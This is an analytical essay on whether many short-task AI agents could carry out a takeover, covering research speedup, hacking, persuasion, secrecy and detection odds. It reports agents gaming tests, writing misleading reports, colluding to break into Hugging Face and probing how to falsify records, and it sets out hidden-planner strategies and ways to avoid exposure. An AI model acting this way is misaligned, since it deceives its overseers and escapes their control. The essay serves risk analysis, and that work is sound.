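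Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that people who expect AI to move easily from month-long tasks to projects of any size underestimate the work of managing those projects. The author played a leading role in two software projects, one of about a person-year and one of roughly 100 person-years, and considers managing a large project a complex job in itself. If so, even perfectly divided work needs someone who can do that job, or records good enough to replace that person.

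The historical cases can't show which of the two is necessary, because nobody tried replacing Groves every week. Replacing Cortés would have posed a difficulty, though, because his allies had dealt with him in person and might not have trusted a stranger who had only read the notes. AI agents may have an advantage here. A second copy of an agent could read the full record of earlier conversations and continue in the same voice, and the person on the other side might not notice the change. Experiments with relays have only begun to test whether the copy would also make equally good decisions.

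### What successful cases leave out

Most of these cases are famous because they succeeded. A failed coup may take just as much work, so a labor estimate may not distinguish it from a successful one. In 1972, for example, four Moroccan air force jets fired on the king's airliner at close range, reportedly on the orders of the defense minister, Mohammad Oufkir, the most powerful man in the country after the king. Luttwak recounts that the plane landed safely, loyal troops arrested hundreds of people at the rebels' air base, and Oufkir was dead by the end of the day.

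Kokotajlo partly answers the charge of cherry-picking. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that similar conquests must have happened at around the same time, and only then found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. He also points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he had not picked two successes from a long list of failures. But he was looking for another success, and all three conquerors came from the same part of Europe, so the three cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

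Secret operations have the opposite problem. Security researchers could study Stuxnet only because someone discovered it, and an operation that stayed hidden might have needed more or less labor. The cases also differ so much that an average of their labor or duration would be meaningless. None of them gave anyone control over humanity, and Cortés, for example, could finish his conquest without the rest of the world trying to stop him.

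Human limits probably made some of these efforts slower than they would be for AIs. Coup plotters have to bargain over rewards because each wants a good position afterward, while copies of one AI might not care which copy gets what. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well enough to win even while competing with each other, but he gives little argument for this in the post. AI agents also don't get sick or homesick, and sickness was the most common reason for quitting construction work at Hanford. But if each session starts a new agent from notes, agents are replaced far more often than construction workers, so total relearning could be larger even if each new agent catches up in minutes.

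Human leaders also had a standing with others that would be hard for an AI to copy. The soldiers in Ghana followed officers whose rank they recognized, and Manhattan Project workers had reason to trust their employers even though they didn't know what the work was for. Kokotajlo suggests that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first meetings with the emperors partly because they claimed to represent a powerful state. An AI would need people with that kind of standing to act for it, or would have to hide that it was giving the orders.

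## Which parts of an AI takeover could be divided, and which could not?

Past conquests, coups and secret projects all mixed work that divides easily with work that doesn't. A takeover by AI agents presumably would too, though in different proportions, because agents are easy to copy and lack bodies. How much a large number of agents could achieve depends on which kinds of work the plan requires.

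### Many minds, fast minds and better minds

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a machine could far surpass human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

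Bostrom thinks a collective does best on problems that split into parts, which separate workers can solve at the same time and check independently, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain. Faster minds have the advantage on problems that take a long series of steps. Some problems may be beyond the direct reach of anything but a better mind, just as an office building full of mediocre writers probably can't write the masterpiece that one great novelist can.

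A large group of short-task agents would be a collective whose members also think fast. Its numbers would supply the total labor, and its speed would reduce the time taken by the longest chain of thinking. Neither would help with an indivisible piece of work that is too hard for every member. But Bostrom adds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A collective that can't do a piece of work might be able to build a mind that can, which makes AI research especially important in a takeover.

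Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity through numbers. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. Even 100 million copies would supply the labor of more than 400 Manhattan Projects. They would have no bodies, but they could earn money, recruit human allies and design machines.

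If this estimate is even roughly right, total labor wouldn't be the obstacle. But Karnofsky's copies are human-level, so some of them could presumably direct a campaign for years, as General Groves did. A hundred million agents that can each complete only tasks of a week or less could supply as much labor, but there might be none among them able to direct it.

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei lists what would still limit "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Cells and animals take time to grow, and hardware takes time to build. Some questions need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow progress, and the laws of physics can't be broken. Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold speedup from millions of very fast geniuses. The essay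 is about benefits such as curing diseases, but most of these limits would apply to hostile agents too. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time.

How much AI accelerates a field of research depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025). All three vary greatly between the kinds of work a takeover might need.

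### AI research: what a thousand researchers add

AI research seems to divide well, since one agent can test a new mix of training data while another speeds up the training code and a third looks for bugs. But two teams that discover the same thing have produced only one discovery between them, and the more agents there are, the more of them will be doing work that another agent has already made unnecessary.

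Economists describe this loss with an exponent. In the version that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, technology advances at a rate of

δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is the research effort and δ is a constant. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.4, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4). They would need 23 days to make the progress that the original number would make in a year, compared with less than nine hours if they duplicated no work.

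Nobody knows the right exponent for AI agents. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled estimates from economic studies and found an average of about 0.2. At that exponent, 1,000 average researchers would achieve no more than one average researcher working at four times the normal speed, which seems too pessimistic for an AI company. The paper also found some publication bias, and the estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labor.

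When the exponent is well below 1, making each agent faster raises the pace much more than adding agents does. With an exponent of 0.4, having ten times as many agents multiplies the pace by 2.5, while having each agent work ten times faster multiplies it by ten, as long as their experiments keep up.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit, as the formula implies. With an exponent of 0.4, the formula implies that a billion times as many researchers would make a year's progress in about two hours. But no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell argues that there is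 a limit at any moment to how many researchers can be useful. Raising that limit takes better tools for dividing and recombining work, such as simulators and systems for running teams of agents, and developing those tools also takes research.

Trammell expects AI to raise the ceiling a great deal at first, because copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. But copies also think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

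Tadepalli has a more basic objection to counting researchers. If only the total effort matters, some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a range of tasks that are all necessary. AI can do a share α of them, and people do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity then can't exceed what people could do alone multiplied by

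(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about 6 times what people could do alone, and if it can do 90%, about 370 times.

Those figures assume that human researchers do the remaining tasks. Without them, research capacity in the model falls to zero, however many agents there are. Real research probably wouldn't stop completely, since agents could do some tasks badly or find another approach. Still, agents working for an AI company can leave the tasks they can't do to its staff, while agents doing research in secret would have to do every essential task themselves.

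### Waiting for experiments

Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. An agent with a hundred chips can run a hundred experiments at once, but it can't use any of their results to design the others. If it runs them one after another on a single chip, they take a hundred times as long, but it can learn from each before starting the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore distinguishes computing power spread over time from the same amount used all at once.

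According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the longest waits come from training large models, which can take three months or more. If each generation of models has to help design the next, at most four fit into a year. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

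Agents may also run out of computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research as a combination of thinking and experiments. If thinking can't easily replace experiments, adding agents without adding chips soon stops helping. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone couldn't make AI progress explode. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow that much.

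Better judgment yields more from the same experiments, and TasteVal measures this effect. In each of its eight tasks, a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent writes the code. The budget is 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results 2.3 times as efficiently (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. This kind of efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025.

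The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the solutions and found none that contained a truly new component. The human experts' solutions didn't contain one either, which weakens this as a criticism.

TasteVal also tested whether research can be split between an agent that designs experiments and one that codes them. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 times the expert level when it designed the experiments and could only make requests of the coding agent and read its reports. When one agent did everything, the score was 0.80. The difference is well within chance, and the divided version cost about twice as much. An agent designing an experiment apparently doesn't need to see the code, at least when the reports are good.

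Models can also save time by predicting results rather than waiting for them. In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

### What agents have achieved in AI research

TasteVal gives the model a problem and a quick way to score solutions. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Choosing a worthwhile problem may be harder still. On an Anthropic benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

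In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an Epoch AI experiment that gave agents more of the job. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a way of improving an already trained model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither agent had seen, in which the model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance made their methods look better, then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that were probably trained on descriptions of the human method did better, but still didn't match it.

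The test doesn't show what a thousand agents could have found, but if they had shared the same budget, each would have had only three hours of chip time. The misleading reports could do more damage in a team, because a lead agent that believed them would assign other agents to build on a method that doesn't work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to reach a similar conclusion about research without a clear test of success.

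AI research companies are nevertheless speeding up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

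Much of the evidence is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

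Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup from AI at 1.6 times for engineering work but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for AI progress as a whole, because progress also depends on other labor and on experiments. METR's higher figure suggests that AI now helps with much more than engineering, or that these bottlenecks were weaker than they looked.

METR's result is compatible with Epoch AI's because Anthropic's agents work with people. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People were more closely involved in the other 74%. So there is good evidence that agents speed up a human research organization, but much less evidence that they could replace one.

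### Computer intrusion

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes an operation that used Claude against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move on to the next phase and what information to take.

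The human operators gave Claude small technical tasks that each seemed harmless, and they hid the overall purpose. Claude was therefore a low-context worker, much like an operator at Oak Ridge. GPT-5's time horizon was then a little over two hours, so agents with short horizons could evidently do most of the labor in a long operation once someone had divided it. But the humans chose the targets and made the decisions that connected the phases. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up its findings.

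If the 80 to 90% is a share of labor, and people had to do the rest, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. That would help a spy agency a lot, but it would not help agents acting alone, which would have to make the four to six decisions themselves.

By 2026, agents had organized an intrusion without people dividing up the work for them. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to run security tests in isolation, coordinated on a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

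Agents can hack different targets almost independently, so adding more agents helps a great deal. Within one target, each phase depends on what the previous one achieved. Some phases also have to wait for an employee to do something, or for information that isn't on any computer, as probably happened with Stuxnet. Access to an organization's computers doesn't give lasting control of the organization, since its staff may notice the intruders and shut them out.

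### Money and computing power

Agents could earn money through thousands of separate jobs, and the margins might be high. In TasteVal, an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a human expert cost $9,123. If agents sold such work at half the human cost, they would take in about 16 times what they spent.

But the agents have to be paid before they can expand. Suppose ten agents run on rented computers, and each earns twice what it costs. If they spend everything they earn on running more agents, their number doubles with each round of payments. Ten rounds turn 10 agents into about 10,000. If customers pay monthly, that takes ten months, and if they pay daily, ten days. The agents can shorten this only by finding customers who pay sooner, borrowing, or earning more on each job. Eventually they would also run out of customers or of computers to rent, and new data centers take a long time to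 build.

There is little evidence on whether agents can run a business for long, and it is old. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Each sale was a simple task, but the shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. Claude decided to stop offering them but started again within days. Newer models are much more capable, but the example shows how a business can fail even when each task is easy, if nobody sticks to a policy.

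Agents inside an AI company might not need to earn money. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI reaches expert level, assuming it costs the same to run as today's AI. Agents attempting a takeover from inside would have to divert computing power or keep using it for approved work, while agents outside would have to acquire it first.

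### Persuasion and political alliance

A human politician can have perhaps a dozen serious conversations a day, while agents could have a million at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which short conversations with language models shifted people's stated political views. The models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, even though those claims tended to be less accurate. But persuading someone to agree more strongly with a policy is very different from persuading them to join a risky alliance.

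People often join such an alliance only after others have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, a 1978 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, illustrates this with a crowd of 100 people. One person will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The whole crowd ends up rioting, one person at a time. If the person who needed to see one rioter instead needs to see two, only the first person riots.

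Suppose the 100 people are officials who each take a day to react. The alliance then takes 100 days to form, however many agents are available to talk to them. But the agents could talk to all the officials in parallel and make them less cautious. If each official now needs to see only half as many others join first, rounded down, the alliance grows from 2 people on the first day to 6, 14, 30, 62 and finally 100 on the sixth. Parallel conversations can therefore shorten a process that looks strictly sequential, as long as persuasion does make people less cautious.

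Having many agents helps less when success depends on one person. A thousand agents can't usefully talk to the same defense minister at once, and the minister may trust an adviser only after months of good advice. The agents could divide the research and advise the minister under one name, but they would still have to wait for the minister to see whether the advice was right.

### Industry and armed force

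Designing factories and operating machines are both easy to divide among many workers, as the Manhattan Project showed, but building the factories takes time. Chan and colleagues focus on AI progress through better software partly because new computing hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Suppose agents control 10,000 robots that can build another 10,000 in six months, along with everything the new ones need. Reaching 10 million robots takes about ten doublings, or five years. Adding a million agents to the design team would shorten this only if they found a way to make each doubling faster. Such improvements could be large, but the agents would have to build and test the better robots with the ones they already had.

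Agents could instead try to take control of existing factories and armies, as coup plotters do, but people would have to obey them. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important government functions could reduce how much human support someone needs to seize power. If software did the work of most soldiers and officials, controlling it might matter more than winning those people over. The task would then be much more like hacking or persuasion than like building new factories and armies.

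There is no direct evidence of AI agents doing this kind of work on a large scale. The historical record is the best guide, but it mostly comes from a time when every soldier could refuse an order.

| Kind of work | What divides | What has to happen in order | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Coding and testing known ideas | Rounds of experiments | Training runs and scarce chips |
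| Computer intrusion | Work on separate targets | Phases within each target | Employees' actions and unwritten knowledge |
| Money and computing power | Separate jobs and customers | Reinvesting earnings | Payments, deliveries and data centers |
| Persuasion and alliance | Separate conversations | Joining after others have joined | People's decisions |
| Industry and armed force | Design and operating machines | Using machines to build more machines | Construction and human obedience |

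Only AI research waits mainly for computers. The other work depends more on people and construction, where agents' speed counts for less.

### Does society set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a hospital that wants to use a better AI may still have to retrain staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Thousands of other hospitals have to do the same before health care changes much.

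A takeover might need far less organizational change. Agents running their own operation have no staff to retrain and no procedures to follow. They might also need only a few important organizations to change, and they could choose those that had already given AI the most authority. Slow average adoption across the economy is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the most eager organizations would adopt AI.

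The reply is strongest for a sudden takeover by agents that need little from people. It is weaker if the agents need robots, soldiers or officials, because then they have to wait until institutions have automated that work or enough people agree to help. In gradual disempowerment, the takeover consists largely of adoption, as people hand over one decision after another, and the agents may not need a long campaign. The pace of organizational change probably does determine when that kind of takeover happens, but the agents' short horizons matter much less, because ordinary employers divide the work for them.

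### Could the agents avoid the slowest step?

Sometimes planners can replace a project's longest chain of steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents need 6 months to earn money, 24 to build robots and factories, and 1 to take control, for a total of 31 months. If they could instead spend 12 months winning over the people who run existing factories and armed forces, the plan would take only 13 months. If they waited for people to automate those organizations, it might take 61 months, but the agents would have far less to do.

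Forming an alliance is the quickest of these plans, but it requires the hardest judgments, and a few bad decisions about whom to trust can make it fail. Building robots takes longer but mostly requires labor and materials. Choosing an alliance to avoid the long wait can therefore introduce work that short-task agents can't do. Waiting is also risky, since developers may replace the agents or get better at detecting them.

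Some steps are also hard to move earlier. Agents can't spend money before they have it. A potential ally may want to see some sign of strength before joining, but that sign may alert everyone else. The agents would probably have to leave their most conspicuous acts until late, even if starting them early would save the most time.

Putting AI research first would be the most powerful change. Bostrom's point about the three forms of superintelligence suggests that short-task agents could get past their own limits by helping to develop an AI that can handle much longer tasks, then leaving the rest of the takeover to it. An AI company would supply the chips, money and human researchers, because it wants the better AI too.

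The time this would take is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research match historical estimates and no other bottleneck appears. Tadepalli's simulations don't include limits on training runs or experiments, and in 49% of them progress speeds up indefinitely without more chips or researchers. The old agents would benefit only if the new AI shared their aims, which they might find as hard to ensure as people do.

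## Would many separate agents keep to one hidden aim?

Short-task agents couldn't rely on a more capable AI to share their aims, and they might not share aims with each other. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem got their goal from people and could write it down where anyone could read it. Agents attempting a takeover would have to get a goal from somewhere else, know which messages to trust, and keep people from discovering the attempt. All of this is harder if the attempt takes thousands of short sessions, because an agent starting a session has only its training and whatever it can read.

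### Three ways to organize a hostile campaign

In the simplest arrangement, every agent wants the takeover. Each copy of the model starts with that aim if it comes from training, but agents have to pass it on in their notes if it arises during the work. Workers need a horizon long enough for their own pieces of the work, plus the judgment to notice when an ordinary assignment gives them a chance to help. Planners can work in relays, since each new one already shares the aim and only has to learn the state of the plan. But any agent could expose the plan.

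Alternatively, one planner could keep the aim to itself and hand out pieces that look harmless, as General Groves did at Oak Ridge and as the hackers who used Claude for espionage did. The workers then only need to be capable of very short tasks. But the planner has to choose, check and combine the pieces, invent a believable reason for each, and do without advice on the plan from workers who don't know its purpose. It has to keep this up for the whole campaign, possibly for years, unless a successor can take over from notes, which would have to include the hidden aim.

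People could also lose control to AI systems without any system aiming for it. Suppose a thousand companies let AI systems set their budgets, and each system recommends giving AI more decisions because that saves money. After ten years, people may no longer be able to run the companies themselves. This would be a form of gradual disempowerment. No agent needs to plan beyond its ordinary job, and there is no plot to discover. But because no agent is pursuing the outcome, none would look for a way around a government ban on the practice.

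| | Every agent shares the aim | One hidden planner | No one holds the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What planners must manage | The state of the plan, possibly in relays | The whole campaign, plus a cover story for each piece | There is no planner |
| What workers must manage | Their own pieces, plus noticing chances to help | Their own pieces | Their ordinary jobs |
| Who could reveal a plot | Any agent | The planner, or a worker that guesses | There is no plot |

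A campaign could also mix these, with ten planners that share the aim and 10,000 workers that know nothing about it.

### Does dividing the work divide the aim?

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI need not be a single agent with long-term goals. It could consist of many separate services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document, designing a circuit or training another service. Together, they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including AI research. But a translation service has only a document, a budget and a standard of quality, so nothing in its task gives it a reason to influence who governs the country.

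Drexler also argued that people can prevent such systems from colluding. Suppose a company asks three AI systems to check a design for sabotage. To deceive the company, all three would have to give matching false answers. That is hard to arrange if the systems were trained differently, share no memory, and are each rewarded for exposing the others' mistakes.

One reply is that a company that buys planning, coding and checking services will probably want software that joins them together. A planner that directs other services for months is in effect an agent with a long-term goal. The agents of 2026 are also less separate than Drexler's argument requires. Large teams often consist of copies of one general model, so whatever makes one copy misbehave may affect the rest.

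Drexler is right that dividing a project among workers doesn't give them a common aim, and anyone who predicts a united AI workforce has to explain what would unite it. His argument is weaker against scenarios in which the agents don't all share an aim. A hidden planner can use bounded services as easily as an honest one can, and services that all do their jobs well could still add up to gradual disempowerment.

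### Why exposure differs from an ordinary mistake

An agent can rewrite another agent's faulty code, but if people discover a takeover attempt, they can shut down the agents and watch their successors more closely. Suppose each act has a 0.1% chance of exposing the campaign, independently of the others. The chance that 5,000 acts all stay hidden is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. For an even chance of staying hidden, the agents would need to cut the risk to about one in 7,200 per act.

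A campaign could easily involve 5,000 acts, since 100 person-years of labor, at 2,000 working hours a year, divides into 5,000 pieces of 40 hours each. If the main risk is that someone reads the notes at a handover, agents that could manage 400-hour pieces would need only 500 handovers and would stay hidden 61% of the time. Longer task horizons would then help agents keep the secret as well as do the work. If the risk comes from the work itself, the size of the pieces doesn't change the agents' chance of staying hidden.

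Voting and retrying, the usual remedies for unreliable agents, can make exposure more likely unless the repeated work is hidden from outsiders. Suppose a campaign has 500 pieces, and each attempt at a piece has a 0.1% chance of exposing the campaign. If the agents attempt each piece once, the campaign has a 61% chance of staying hidden. If they attempt each piece ten times to be sure of a success, they make 5,000 attempts and the chance falls to 0.7%.

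These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they may not be. Suppose a company's monitoring is equally likely to be weak, catching one act in 10,000, or strong, catching 19 in 10,000. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of hiding all 5,000 acts is now about 30%, because the campaign has a good chance of surviving if the monitoring is weak. The average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a long campaign would stay hidden.

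### How quickly do human secrets leak?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled the risk per person instead of per act. Each of N conspirators has a small chance p of leaking the secret in any year, and one leak is enough to expose it. The probability of exposure within t years is

1 − e^(−t · (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out. The US National Security Agency's surveillance program, which Edward Snowden revealed, gave a rate of about four leaks per million people per year, based on 30,000 staff over six years. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave nearly the same rate. A scandal over misleading forensic evidence at the FBI gave a rate 60 times higher, based on 500 staff over six years.

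At the lowest rate, up to 2,521 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure. At the FBI's rate, the formula allows only 42. Oddly, the formula also caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so even a conspiracy of a billion people would have a 37% chance of lasting a year.

Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes estimated the leak rate from three secrets that all came out. Nobody can count the secrets that people have kept, so the true leak rate could be much lower. But Grimes also counted each organization's whole staff, not just the people who knew. If only 300 of the 30,000 NSA employees had known about the program, the estimated leak rate would be 100 times higher. These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

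Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's point that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, found misconduct at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. So the number of people who might stumble on a secret may matter more than the number keeping it. Finally, a conspiracy can succeed even if it is exposed later. Agents attempting a takeover would need secrecy only until people could no longer stop them.

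### Copies as conspirators

Grimes's model assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, makes this assumption explicit. If 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of confessing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But 1,000 copies of one AI model in the same situation might all confess or all stay silent. Adding copies may therefore increase the risk of a leak much less than adding people, although copies that have read different things can still behave differently.

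The number of agents can also change by the hour. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, gives a version of the formula that adds up risk over time for groups whose size changes. At the lowest leak rate, 100,000 conspirators working for one day run roughly the same risk as 274 working for a year. But if AI agents do weeks of human work in a day, they also take weeks' worth of risks in that day. Risk per act is therefore probably a better measure for them than risk over time, which seems to favor a large, fast workforce.

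Agents have no spouse to confide in and may feel no guilt, but a developer can investigate them in ways that would be impossible with people. It can read their stored reasoning, put a copy back in the same situation, or question a thousand copies separately. A short-task agent also has to write its plan down or lose it at the end of the session, while a human plotter can remember one for years. Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, which may be the greatest risk for a group of AI agents.

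### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far of agents acting together on a large scale without permission. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tests, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents looking for a way to cheat on these tests found that they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

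Most agents seem to have wanted to pass their tests. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the program that scored them or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or strengthen the group. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

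The agents organized themselves quickly. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, it gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same test and a much larger budget. The newcomer then directed projects involving hundreds of agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. So at least one planner handed over its job through notes, although both planners worked on a scale of days rather than years.

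Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own tests so that others could learn from the results. METR saw no agents trying to free-ride on the group's work, and very few explicit trades. If agents in a takeover behaved this way, they could avoid much of the bargaining over rewards that slows human coup plotters.

The agents were less good at knowing whom to trust. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have accepted a signature without checking it. Another agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

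The agents also shared a mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tests, but they believed OpenAI's scorer would check for answers obtained that way and reject them. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around this check, which didn't exist. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which may be why so many made the same mistake. It also means the incident doesn't test Drexler's claim about systems that differ from each other.

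More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, but that figure doesn't show how often agents in general would join one. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never used the board.

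The incident is also weak evidence of a lasting common goal. The agents cooperated because they all wanted to get past what they thought was the same scorer, and they might have had no reason to cooperate after that. Their organization was fragile too. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Something outside their control probably shut them down. Activity fell sharply, though the attack had also produced little that was useful for fooling the scorer.

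The agents also didn't try very hard to hide from people. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small tests of ways to falsify those records, but the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about avoiding human attention. Still, none of them told a human what was happening, and METR found only three to six that considered it. By Grimes's logic, each of the 1,200 participants should have been a chance for a leak, but these agents mostly seem to have thought that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it.

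Discovery didn't stop this kind of behavior at first. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, and on July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and two days later replaced the system they had been using, erasing their messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found each other again. New agents in the same situation invented the same solution, without needing to remember a plan. A group of copies can therefore keep a tendency to act in a certain way even after its notes, and any plan in them, are deleted.

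METR's account has limits. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had lied or missed something.

### Does a shared habit survive a handover?

Agents in a long campaign would have to keep the same aim from one session to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, asked the simpler question of whether agents pick up cheating from each other and keep cheating on new tasks. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve.

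When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see each other's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one cheated.

The habit partly carried over to a second problem. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the habit mostly disappeared, and the rates were 39% and 32%.

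This suggests that short-task agents can't count on a bad influence in one session lasting into the next. Their training has to supply the aim, or someone has to put it in the notes. Vaid's agents weren't trying to pass on a hidden aim. Agents that tried might do better, but their notes would then be evidence against them.

A single dissenter could also make a large difference. In one experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated when one honest agent gave a warning, and only 2 did when there were two warnings. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but every agent followed the rules on the next problem.

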